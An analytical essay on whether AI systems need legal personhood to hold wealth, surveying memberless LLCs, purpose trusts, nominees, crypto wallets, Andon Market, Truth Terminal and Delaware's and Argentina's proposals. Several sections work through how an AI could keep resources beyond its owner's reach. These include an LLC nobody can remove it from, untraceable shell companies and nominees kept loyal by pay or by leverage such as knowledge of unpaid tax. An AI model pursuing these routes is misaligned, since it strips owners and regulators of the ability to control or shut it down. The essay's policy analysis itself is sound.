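An AI system could use these companies even in states that do not accept them. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts settle disputes about a company's internal governance by the law of the state that chartered it. If Virginia accepted a memberless LLC, an Ohio court would normally apply Virginia law to decide who governs it. The LLC could then buy property and make contracts in Ohio while a program directed it under Virginia's rules.

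The internal affairs doctrine doesn't exempt a company from local taxes, licences or consumer law. States can also contest the doctrine. Bayern cites *VantagePoint v. Examen*, a 2005 case in which Delaware's supreme court applied Delaware law to a merger vote at a Delaware company. A California statute would have applied that state's voting rules to some companies doing most of their business there. A state that objected to memberless companies could pass a similar statute, and its own courts might enforce it even if Delaware's would not.

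Bayern and colleagues conclude that other major legal systems, including those of Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, offer broadly similar openings for memberless companies controlled by software, but that most are less open-ended than American LLC law.

Their German example is the GmbH, the country's standard private company. A GmbH must have a member when it is formed, but it can later lose its only member, for example by inheriting that member's shares. German lawyers have debated the resulting "no-man" company since 1915. The prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution, though some consider it illegal and others think it can last indefinitely. Some object that a permanent no-man company would have nobody to make decisions, but Bayern and colleagues think this objection is much weaker once software can make them. Another objection, which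 better software does not resolve, is that founders could use such a company to evade the law on foundations.

All three countries also require a human in the management of their usual company forms. A GmbH needs a human managing director, a British company needs at least one human director, and a Swiss company needs a representative who lives in Switzerland. The founder could choose someone obedient, but the AI system would then depend on that person continuing to obey. Bayern and colleagues also consider British limited liability partnerships, which have no directors.

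### An identity to trade behind

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the UCLA law professor LoPucki accepts Bayern's legal argument and is alarmed by it. He argues that an algorithm can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company in most countries, so banning memberless LLCs would not be enough. He is especially concerned that a company gives an algorithm an identity. A supplier or landlord deals with a named business that can sign contracts and hold property, and may never learn that no human controls it, so the algorithm can trade and accumulate wealth undetected. LoPucki expects criminal businesses to benefit most, partly because the police cannot arrest a program.

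If he is right, legal identity does add to AI power, but an AI system can borrow one from a company. The borrowed identity might even be more useful than AI personhood, because it could conceal the AI system. A statute that recognised AI systems would probably put them on a list, so anyone dealing with one could find out what it was. An AI system could direct an LLC called Harbor Translations without appearing on any such list. AI persons could conceal themselves in the same way if the law let them own ordinary companies, which would make the two routes harder to tell apart.

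Daniel Gervais and John Nay discussed the possibility of companies without humans in *Science* in 2023. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarises that article as finding that several states have no clear legal bar to a company that an AI agent runs without human leadership. This claim is more cautious than Bayern's. A court could still interpret existing law as prohibiting such a company, and a bank or landlord might not want to take that risk.

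Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay's co-author, told the state's AI commission in July 2025 that an AI system could perhaps raise money or buy companies but probably couldn't start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules. Government Technology reported the remark in *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. Her doubt was about forming the LLC, which a human does in Bayern's construction before the program takes over.

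The remark is more relevant to growth. LoPucki reports Bayern's observation that an algorithm controlling one company could form others and put more algorithms in charge of them. If forming a company requires a human, the algorithm would have to find one each time. It could presumably pay someone to file, so the rule would add a cost and a possible witness without stopping the process. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Delaware has since drawn up a special type of company for AI agents to manage, which was still a proposal in November 2026.

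### Andon Market

LoPucki also assumed that algorithms could support themselves. He wrote in 2018 that most commentators thought programs as sophisticated as the best Go programs of the time could run profitable businesses. The suggested businesses included vending machines. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, has since tried several. Its AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the agent into giving away the stock.

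In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. SFist (2026) reported that Andon Labs let Luna use the company's credit card and told it to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna, which then ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the shop ready for opening day but did not schedule any staff to work that day.

Pirate Wires describes Andon Labs as the company that owns the shop, although the shop's website, Andon Market, advertised "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and named Luna as "Owner". Andon Labs signed the three-year lease before handing the space to Luna, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, and formally employs the shop's workers, according to Fortune (2026). There is no sign of a separate LLC, with or without members.

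Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that Luna had full autonomy except over the lease, which the founders had to sign. Moneywise repeated his remark but added that Andon Labs' staff still approved significant purchases. A company directed by Luna could have signed the lease in its own name, though a landlord would probably have wanted a human or an established firm to guarantee the rent, as landlords often do with new businesses.

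Luna's power over staff has similar limits. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August Luna chose to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after losing track of the lateness policy it had written. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, this was a recommendation that humans at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out, though headlines called it the first time an AI had fired a human.

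Andon Labs has not published a document stating who can switch Luna off, but the company runs the software and pays the bills, so it is hard to see who could stop it from shutting Luna down. A photograph that accompanied KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) in December shows Luna running on Claude Fable 5.2, so somebody had already replaced the original model and kept the name. Anthropic could presumably also end Luna's work by refusing to supply a model.

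The business has done badly. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, an early post on the shop's blog, reported growing revenue after 13 days. But by September, Luna's $100,000 was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate, about $8,000 a month, the money would run out in the spring of 2027, with two years left on the lease. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

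Andon Labs' other businesses have had similar results. Its AI-run café in Stockholm makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

In December, Andon Labs published a broader test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had its own bank account and debit card. All fifteen lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and together they made 12 sales. One, Translated by Tomorrow, made a single sale and lost $104. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the smallest average loss, sold nothing and spent little.

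These results are weak evidence about what AI systems could earn. Few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours, and the founders of Andon Market did not expect it to be lucrative. An AI agent is also less suited to running a gift shop than to selling software. But the experiments show that an AI system can already spend from a bank account, direct human staff and run a shop without being a legal person. Legal personhood would not have brought Luna the customers it lacked.

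### Managing a company and being impossible to remove

Andon Market supports the redundancy claim only for AI systems that manage a business for someone else. The table compares Andon Market with the two arrangements that Bayern treats as nearly equivalent.

| | Who holds title to the assets? | Who can take them away? | Who can go to court? | Who can remove the AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, its creditors and the tax authority | Andon Labs, and anyone with a claim against it | Andon Labs |
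| LLC whose members must act unanimously | The LLC | Its creditors and the tax authority; its members, if they all agree or a court dissolves it | The LLC, and anyone with a claim against it | All the members together |
| Zero-member LLC, if courts accept it | The LLC | Its creditors and the tax authority | The LLC, and anyone with a claim against it | Nobody inside the company; the state could dissolve it |

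If Luna had made $1 million, Andon Labs could have kept the money and closed the shop. In a zero-member LLC, the money would stay under the system's direction, subject to tax and debts. To keep it there, the system would have to respond to lawsuits, since a company that doesn't can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the system could hire a lawyer when necessary, or that the founder could put one on retainer from the start.

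For an AI system using money for its own ends, the claim that legal personhood is redundant therefore depends on arrangements that are more fragile than Luna's but give the system much more independence. A few loyal members could probably provide that independence today. A company with no members would be more secure against greedy insiders, but only if courts let it exist.

Replacing the model would be harder too. Andon Labs could move Luna from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5.2 because it controlled the business, but the founder of a zero-member LLC would have to decide in advance how the company could change its model. An agreement that named one model would leave the company with an increasingly outdated manager. If the agreement let the model choose its successor, the new model might have different goals. If it let a human choose, that human would have a way to remove the AI system.

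## Trusts, nominees and crypto wallets

An AI system can also direct money without running a company. A trustee might hold the money and act on the system's instructions. A nominee, who is the owner in name but follows another's instructions, might keep it in their own bank account. Or the system might hold the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet. In each case the system would have only de facto control, which would last until someone with the title or a copy of the key stopped cooperating.

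### Trusts for a purpose

In a trust, the trustee legally owns property but must use it for the benefit of other people, the beneficiaries. The settlor, who provides the property, sets the terms. If the trustee spends the trust's money on himself, the beneficiaries can sue, and a court can make him repay it and replace him.

An AI system can't currently be a trustee, because a trustee holds title and only a legal person can do that. *Robo-Executor* (2026), an article by the Ontario law firm Hull & Hull on who may administer a dead person's estate, points out that the province's definition of "person" includes corporations but not AI systems. An AI system also can't be a beneficiary in the ordinary sense, because it has no legal rights to enforce against the trustee.

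A settlor can still tell the trustee to follow an AI system's output. The founder of the translation business might transfer $1 million to a trust company, on terms that require the company to invest and spend the money as the system directs. On *Legacy Planning, Once Removed*, an American trusts lawyer's podcast, Murphy discusses an AI "trustee" as a potentially powerful future way to carry out a settlor's wishes, but one with pitfalls. Brown (2025), in *Trusts & Trustees*, rejects AI trustees and would limit AI to operational work, because trustees must use their own discretion and judgment. If courts agree, a trustee who simply obeyed the system would risk a claim for breach of duty, and one who used their own judgment could overrule it.

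Human beneficiaries also threaten the system's control. In English law, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the trust property can agree to end the trust and divide the property among themselves. A purpose trust removes this danger because it has no beneficiaries to claim the money, just as a zero-member LLC has no members to claim it. The trustee must spend the money on a stated purpose, such as keeping the translation system running.

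There may also be no one who can make the trustee carry out the trust. Around 1900, the legal historian Frederic Maitland described in *The Unincorporated Body* how English law came to accept charitable trusts without identifiable owners. If a trustee must sell some land and divide the proceeds among the twelve poorest women of a parish, those women are identifiable owners. If he must instead distribute the rent every year to whichever twelve women he thinks most deserving, the trust has a purpose but no identifiable owners. The Attorney General takes part in lawsuits over charities, so somebody can still hold the trustee to account. But Maitland also cites an 1889 case in which an English judge upheld a trust to maintain particular horses and dogs, although it was not charitable and no one could enforce it.

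Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the law traditionally required a trust to have a beneficiary only to ensure that someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee. American law has since allowed trusts for pets and for frozen human remains, and Crawford thinks it most likely also allows trusts for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions. A founder could presumably name a human to enforce such a trust.

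Such a trust would be a poor way to build a fortune, though. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many American states follow, allows non-charitable purpose trusts but limits them to 21 years unless a state chooses otherwise. It also lets a court return any money that exceeds what the purpose requires. If hosting the translation system cost $50,000 a year, a fund of $1 million would look reasonable, but a fund of $11.5 million would give the founder's heirs a good argument for taking most of it. The founder could choose a more expensive purpose, such as translating every book ever published, but the system would then have to spend the money on translating them.

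### English businesses that did without incorporation

Trusts with human beneficiaries have supported far larger undertakings. For centuries, incorporating an English organisation required permission from the Crown or Parliament. Many groups never asked for it and instead put their property in the names of trustees, who gave the courts the definite owner they wanted. Maitland mentions clubs, synagogues and Roman Catholic cathedrals whose buildings belonged to trustees, and concludes that "in truth and in deed we made corporations without troubling king or parliament". Springbett's *How trust funds made the modern world* says that the London Stock Exchange and the insurance market Lloyd's also began as trusts.

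*The Common Law Corporation* (Morley 2016) shows how this worked in business. Around 1700, an entrepreneur named Thomas Houghton leased a supply of water from the City of London. He assigned the lease to four trustees, who divided the profits into 900 shares and sold them to the public at £10 each. The buyers were legally beneficiaries, but their position was much like that of shareholders in a modern company. The business failed because the city's pipe delivered only about a third of the promised water.

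When Britain made incorporation freely available in 1844, trusts outnumbered corporations by more than ten to one. Only four of the 882 large business trusts existing at the time incorporated. Morley argues that the rest had little reason to do so, because courts already gave trusts close equivalents of limited liability, tradable shares and protection from the shareholders' personal creditors.

This is strong historical support for the redundancy claim, at least for humans. Houghton's investors got most of the benefits of a company without creating a new legal person. But the investors were legal persons themselves and could sue a dishonest trustee, which an AI system in their place could not do.

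The earliest English trusts are a closer comparison. In the early 1300s, landowners began transferring land to friends to avoid taxes that fell due when an owner died. Courts would not enforce these arrangements, so the friend could keep the land or pledge it to his own creditors. Landowners used them anyway, and the practice was spreading rapidly by the late 1300s, which suggests that many people will honour an agreement that no court enforces. But enough trustees broke their promises that landowners sought help from other authorities, and in the 1390s the Court of Chancery began enforcing the arrangements. Landowners could petition for that change and were rich and powerful enough to get it.

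### Why a contract is not enough

In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argue that without company, partnership and trust law, a business would lose asset partitioning, because contracts alone can't keep a firm's assets safe from the personal creditors of the people behind it.

Suppose some investors transfer $500,000 to a manager, who promises by contract to use it only for their business. The investors' creditors can no longer seize the money, but the manager's creditors can, because it now belongs to him. If he stops paying his mortgage, the bank can claim the business's money as well as his house.

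The manager could try to solve this by getting every personal creditor to give up any claim to the $500,000, including the bank, the credit-card company and anyone else he might ever owe. But he would have a motive to skip some of them, since lenders offer better terms to a borrower who appears to have an extra $500,000. The investors could sue him for breaking his promise, but if he were insolvent they would have to share what was left with his other creditors.

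Under trust law, a trustee's personal creditors generally cannot take property he holds for others, even if the creditors never agreed to this. Hansmann and Kraakman count the trust as a legal entity because of this rule. Morley writes that it was never a separate juridical person, but the disagreement is mostly about the label. In both accounts, a business can do without incorporation only because courts protect its assets in some other way.

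The remaining differences between trusts and companies seem modest. Hofri-Winogradow (2026), in *Should Trusts Be Legal Persons?*, cautiously favours making ordinary trusts legal persons, partly because the property would no longer have to be transferred to each new trustee. That would be convenient for an AI system whose trust had to last for decades, but it would not let the system sue the trustee.

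### What binds a nominee

An AI system with no trust or company behind it might rely on a nominee. Suppose the translation system acts for no human, and a man named Victor holds $500,000 for it in his bank account. He pays bills when it tells him to, and it pays him $2,000 a month. Then he stops answering and keeps the money.

The system cannot sue Victor. A person or firm that had been using the system to earn the money might claim it, but if there is none, it is hard to see who could bring a case. His creditors could take the money, and if he died it would probably go to his family.

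Victor's pay may not be enough to keep him honest. He earns $24,000 a year as a nominee, but if he stole the $500,000 and invested it at 5%, he would get $25,000 a year indefinitely. To match that, the system would have to pay him the fund's entire return, leaving nothing to compound.

In practice the system would have to pay Victor more, because he cannot count on keeping the job. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the system will spend the money or move it to someone else. At a 5% discount rate, his $24,000 a year is worth $144,000 to him today. The system would have to offer about $83,000 a year to make staying honest worth as much to him as taking the money, and the fund would run out within eight years.

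A purely selfish nominee is therefore nearly useless for saving, but more useful for spending. If Victor never holds more than $10,000 at a time, the same calculation gives about $1,700 a year as the minimum pay needed to keep him honest. An AI system could plausibly pay many people that much to sign leases or receive parcels. Dividing the $500,000 among fifty nominees would limit the loss from any one theft, but the total pay needed to keep them honest would be the same.

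Real people are often more honest than Victor, and the system might have other ways to deter him from stealing. It might know something he would rather hide, such as tax he failed to pay on his fees. Revealing this could also expose the fund, so the threat is more useful for deterring theft than for remedying it. Victor might also depend on the system for something worth more to him than the fund. For example, if it did all the work in his profitable business, he would lose that business by stealing. This deterrent seems more reliable, though it weakens once he can rent an equally good model elsewhere.

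The remaining option is a human sponsor who can sue Victor on the system's behalf. A written agreement could make Victor hold the money in trust for the sponsor, and a court would recognise the sponsor's claim. But the sponsor could then lawfully collect the $500,000 and keep it, so the system would still depend on someone's loyalty.

### Buying a company without showing a passport

A nominee might hold the money through a shell company, which has a legal identity but no real business. This could make him and the system harder to find, but it wouldn't make him any more loyal.

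In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a customer could get a company that the authorities could not trace to its owner. Between 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed 7,466 requests to 3,773 firms that form companies, in 182 countries. International standards require authorities to be able to find out who controls a company, which in practice depends on these firms checking their customers' identity. The researchers randomly varied the emails to see whether the firms would be more careful with riskier customers. Some emails came from consultants in countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Others came from supposed government-procurement consultants in highly corrupt countries, or from people who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and held the nationality of a country associated with terrorism.

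Among the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. If firms that refused or never replied are included, a customer would have had to approach about 12 firms on average to get an offer of an untraceable company in the international sample, and about 11 in the United States. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries.

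Firms adjusted their checks to the customer's risk less than the standards require. In the international sample, 8.7% of emails from the low-risk consultants received an offer that required no identification, compared with 8.9% for the corruption profile and 5.4% for the terrorism profile. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that 10% led to an offer with no identification, up from 8.7% in the first round. They warn that the two groups of firms were different and that the change may be too small to mean much, but the results show no improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

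The customers in both rounds were invented, with names, email accounts and plausible messages that an AI system could also produce. Some firms made them offers without asking for any documents, which suggests that those firms would have sold a company to an AI system without noticing. A firm that asked for a certified copy of a passport would have stopped the system or made it find a human. The researchers counted offers and did not run the companies.

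A company also needs somewhere to keep its money. In a related experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, asked banks around the world to open accounts for shell companies. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the experiment covered 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms. Banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost the same, both in their willingness to offer accounts and in how well they identified owners. That is a poor result for risk-based checks, but it doesn't mean that banks opened accounts for anyone who asked.

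### Disclosure of owners in late 2026

Governments have tried to make companies more traceable by requiring them to name their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them. The US Congress did this in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau exempted all companies formed in the United States, so the federal requirement now covers only foreign companies that register to do business there. An LLC like Harbor Translations does not have to report its owners to the bureau. But American banks must still identify the humans behind a company that opens an account.

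The European Union has kept its registers but restricted who can read them. Its Court of Justice ended general public access in 2022 on privacy grounds. A 2024 directive gives access to the authorities and to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put these rules into national law. From July 2027, a separate regulation will require nominee shareholders and directors to disclose whom they act for.

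A register's reliability depends on how well its entries are checked. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found an entry in the British register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025, Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identity, which should make such entries rarer.

Verification would not reveal that an AI system was making a company's decisions, because all these rules define a beneficial owner as a human. If Victor owns a company on paper and takes instructions from a system that acts for nobody, he can truthfully give his own name, because no other human owns or controls the company. The police would still have someone to question, which is useful. Bayern's *Business Law Beyond Business* suggests that public records might track companies' human nominees more directly and that legislatures might reconsider the nominees' liability. Some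 proposals go further and would require every company to have a responsible human.

### Holding a private key

A cryptocurrency wallet lets an AI system do without a nominee. The wallet has a public address, which works like an account number, and a private key, a very large secret number. To make a payment, the holder uses the key to compute a digital signature for that transfer. Other computers on the network can check that the signature matches the address, but they cannot feasibly work out the key from the signature. If the signature is valid and the balance is sufficient, they add the payment to a shared ledger.

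The ledger lists addresses and amounts but not names. No official verifies whether the holder is an adult, a company or a program. A translation system that holds the key to $500,000 can therefore pay anyone who accepts cryptocurrency, at any hour. Victor cannot steal the money because he never holds it.

But anyone who copies the key can use the wallet just as the system can. The ledger doesn't record an owner, so it accepts a thief's signature just as it accepts the system's, whereas a homeowner listed in a land register can recover the house from an intruder who has a key. The system's key also has to be stored on a computer, and whoever runs that computer can often read it. Special hardware can hide the key from the operator, who could still switch the machine off. Some wallets require signatures from several keys, which protects against the theft of one key but may give a human a veto.

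Money in a crypto wallet also buys less than the same sum in a company's bank account. An AI system has no legal name under which to register land or shares, and a bank will generally need to identify a human or an organisation before opening an account. The companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can often freeze them. The system could pay a human to buy a building for it, but the human would own the building, so the system would again be relying on a nominee.

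### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the best-known AI system with a crypto fortune, did not hold the keys to its own crypto wallet. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher, created the chatbot in 2024 and let it post on X. That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, according to the cryptocurrency analysis firm Arkham (2024).

Much more came from a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, which someone else launched in response to Truth Terminal's posts. The chatbot promoted GOAT, and its holdings grew to include 1.93 million of the tokens, according to IQ.wiki. As GOAT's market value rose above $400 million, Truth Terminal's holdings passed $832,000. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* recounts that by October 2024 some people were calling the chatbot the first AI millionaire.

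Truth Terminal could write text but not trade, and Ayrey said publicly that he managed its wallet (IQ.wiki, *Truth Terminal*). Arkham nevertheless describes the chatbot as an active economic participant and shows it replying to Andreessen with a wallet address. Ayrey later sold its holdings of another token, Fartcoin, in a private sale, and explained that the buyer had to hold them "responsibly" (Jakobson, *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*). He asked the chatbot what it wanted and tried to carry out its wishes, so it had influence over him, but it lacked de facto control because he decided which wishes to grant.

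Ayrey seems to have found this arrangement unsatisfactory too. He promised to transfer the wallet to "a legal entity (trust or similar)" and to leave the token holdings alone until it had a transparent way of making decisions. By October 2025 he was building a non-profit foundation, according to the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person* (2025). He said it was meant to ensure the chatbot's autonomy until governments gave AI systems legal rights.

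Unlike a wallet that Ayrey controls, a foundation could open a bank account, sign contracts, and keep Truth Terminal's money separate from his own if he went bankrupt or died. But its directors could refuse the chatbot's requests as easily as Ayrey can.

Truth Terminal is good evidence that an AI system can attract a lot of money without being a legal person. It attracted the money through its fame, and personhood would have added little. The case is weak evidence that an AI system can keep money for its own ends, because a human sympathetic to it held the wallet keys throughout and still wanted a legal structure.

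### A fund that the owner can take back

Ancient Rome had a formal version of this relationship. An enslaved person could not own property, but a slaveholder could let him manage a fund called a *peculium*. Enslaved managers used such funds to run shops, workshops and banks. The fund legally belonged to the slaveholder. The jurist Pomponius, quoted in Justinian's *Digest*, noted that the slaveholder could enlarge, reduce or take away the fund.

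Roman law protected the people who traded with the manager better than it protected him. A supplier he failed to pay could sue the slaveholder, but generally only up to the value of the fund, minus what the manager owed the slaveholder. The supplier could also claim for anything the slaveholder had fraudulently taken out of the fund. This gave the slaveholder something close to limited liability and gave outsiders a reason to extend credit. A modern legislature could set up a similar fund for an AI system without making the system a legal person, and the system's owner would be as free to take the profits as the slaveholder was.

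Yet some enslaved managers grew rich, and some bought their freedom with money from the *peculium*, if the slaveholder agreed. Slaveholders often left a profitable fund alone because they gained from it. Insecure control can therefore last for decades and cover a lot of money. The same is likely to be true of AI systems that make their owners richer, because an owner who earns 8% a year from a system's decisions has little reason to interfere with them.

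Secure control means that the system would keep directing the money even if a human with access to it wanted to stop the system. Suppose the translation system's owner has let it manage $10 million for twenty years, and it decides to spend half on lobbying for a law that the owner opposes. If the money is a *peculium*, the owner can take it back immediately. A nominee could block the spending by refusing to pay the lobbyist, and anyone else with a copy of a wallet's key could block it by moving the money. A purpose trust would resist the owner for longer, provided that lobbying was within its purpose and that the human with the right to enforce it was willing to go to court. An AI that was a legal person and had no owner could hire a lawyer itself, without relying on a human to enforce its control.

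## Personhood as a source of registration, capital and tax duties

Milei bases his case for AI companies on the fact that a legal person that can sue can also be sued. In a statement the Presidencia de la Nación published on 18 June 2026, he replies to Harari that if AI-run firms are riskier than human-run ones, there is more reason to make them legal persons, because their victims will need assets to claim against. Milei writes that if an AI system cheated him, he would much rather face a company with a "net worth" than have no protection at all. The state could punish an AI-run company like any other, and could seize its assets or dissolve it.

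Milei's subject is accountability, and he doesn't predict that it will keep AI systems poor. To reach the brake claim, his argument needs some further premises:

1. AI systems will do business whether or not the law recognises them.
2. When an AI system has no legal person behind it, its victims and the tax authority often have nobody to claim from.
3. A legal person has assets in its own name, and the state can make it register, hold capital and pay tax.
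4. AI systems that would otherwise escape these duties will become legal persons or work through one.
5. So personhood would cost AI systems money and freedom that they would otherwise keep.

Premise 1 comes from Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who think attempts to prohibit AI-run businesses would probably fail. Milei's statement supports premises 2 and 3. Premise 4 gets the least argument, although the conclusion depends on it.

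Premise 2 is true only of AI systems that act for nobody. Suppose the translation system prints the wrong dose on a medicine label, and a court awards a hospital $3 million. If a woman with $5 million has been using the system in her own name, the hospital can collect the full amount from her. If she has put the business in a company with $200,000, the hospital can normally collect only the $200,000. If the system acts for nobody and keeps $200,000 in a crypto wallet, the hospital may get nothing. The hospital can therefore collect up to $200,000 more from the company than from the wallet, but $2.8 million less than from the woman. Most AI systems that earn money today have an owner, as Luna does.

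### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware has drafted the duties in premise 3 in detail. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to design a supervised trial of AI agents in corporate governance after the state legislature passed a resolution on the subject. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose manager is an AI agent. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership working out how industry will take part.

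Suppose the translation business became Harbor Translations AIC. Its name would have to include those three letters or the words they stand for. A public certificate would name its only member and give a "reasonably detailed" statement of its purpose. Before dealing with a client, the company would have to disclose who the member was, that the member had limited liability, and when the trial would end. A supplier dealing with an AIC would know from the start that an AI system ran it, unlike the suppliers LoPucki worries about.

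The company would also need a registered agent to accept legal papers on its behalf. The agent would need a physical office in Delaware, with a human generally present during business hours, and would have to already serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs. An AI system therefore couldn't avoid lawsuits by setting up its own agent and ignoring the papers it received.

The member must provide cash at the start, and the company must always hold at least a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set. The draft gives no figure. If the minimum were $100,000, Harbor Translations would need $100,000 in cash or securities it could sell quickly. Its total assets would also have to exceed its liabilities by more than $100,000, so with debts of $300,000 it would need over $400,000 in total assets. Claims that might arise later also count as liabilities. A company may not pay out profits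 if doing so would leave it short of these requirements. The minimum would restrict a firm with $150,000 much more than one with $100 million, so it would slow AI-run businesses mostly while they were small.

Record-keeping should be cheaper. The AI agent must document "any action" it takes in a signed record, but the signature can be electronic, and software can produce a log at almost no cost. The regulator could demand the records, but Quinn notes that many documents it receives would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so journalists and competitors would learn much less than officials.

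The draft presumes that an AIC knows every fact that its AI agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training, and that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. These presumptions could be expensive. Someone who sues an ordinary company for fraud usually has to show that a human there knew the truth. If Harbor Translations printed the wrong dose, the company would presumably have to prove that its agent did not know the right one, although the correct figure was very likely in the training data. This burden is heavier than the one most human-run companies carry, and it grows with the number of facts the model holds or can derive.

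### Management without ownership

The AI agent would manage all of this without owning any of it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the company can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft only the member could start a lawsuit in the company's name. The member could also retrain the agent, take profits when the capital rules allowed it, and dissolve the company at will, keeping whatever remained after its debts. The member would owe the company duties of loyalty and care, but only the member could sue on the company's behalf to enforce them.

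An AIC also dissolves if it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change this. The draft thus closes the gap that Bayern found in other company statutes. During the trial, only Delaware companies and similar organisations could apply to be members. Each would have to swear that it had the technical ability to shut the AI agent down.

The draft's definitions would also allow human members if the state later made AICs available outside the trial. A member who dies or goes bankrupt automatically stops being the member, and the AIC, left without one, would have to wind up. Unlike an ordinary company, an AIC therefore could not outlive its human member.

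The draft bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, which makes it harder for one AI system to create a chain of companies. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can be a member, and the draft does not stop an AIC from owning an LLC. Harbor Translations AIC could therefore own an LLC that owned a second AIC. An AI system that already directed an LLC through a few loyal human members, as Bayern suggests, could also use that LLC to own an AIC. The committee that admits applicants to the trial could refuse both arrangements, though a permanent law might not have such a committee.

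### The member's liability

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who led the drafting, told the local news site Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial to test an autonomous business behind a liability shield. Under the draft, a member is not liable for what the AIC does merely because she owns it. If the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time, a victim also cannot claim from her on the ground that it was acting as her agent. She loses this protection if she used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business that she should have known was outside its stated purpose.

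The draft's capital rules seem to contradict its liability shield. A member must add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and the company's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose Harbor Translations has $200,000 when the hospital wins its $3 million. If the company's minimum capital is $100,000, it would need more than $3.1 million in assets, so read literally, the draft requires the member to add more than $2.9 million. But a different section protects the member from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". If a court enforced the duty to add money, an AIC would expose its owner to far more liability than an ordinary LLC does. If the court enforced the shield instead, the hospital would get $200,000.

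Experts disagree about whether the shield is too weak or too strong. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the AIC would give owners the intended protection. Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

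The trial would also remove some duties. An applicant can ask for exemption from any Delaware statute, regulation or licensing requirement, except the criminal and consumer protection laws. In return, it accepts close supervision. An official can suspend a company and order its dissolution if there are reasonable grounds to believe it is about to harm the state's residents. The company can appeal to the committee that runs the trial but not to a court.

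The programme would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test. In October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, announced an investigation into the plan's "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency", as a press release carried by Targeted News Service put it. TechSpot reports that he asked Delaware's governor for safety assessments and details of industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. Nobody had introduced the bill in the state's legislature as of 19 November, but Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

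### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's bill would give AI systems more independence than Delaware's. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes a proposal that would let AI agents run a company that holds assets and signs contracts, with human shareholders optional. A company without shareholders could keep all its earnings after tax. Unlike Bayern's zero-member LLC, it would exist under a statute written for the purpose.

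Humans would still have roles in the most autonomous version, which would keep its records on a blockchain. A human legal representative would carry out any act that needs a person's signature. The human promoter who sets up the company would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Where money-laundering rules apply, the company would also need a human compliance officer. According to The Next Web, a director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain answerable for what it does.

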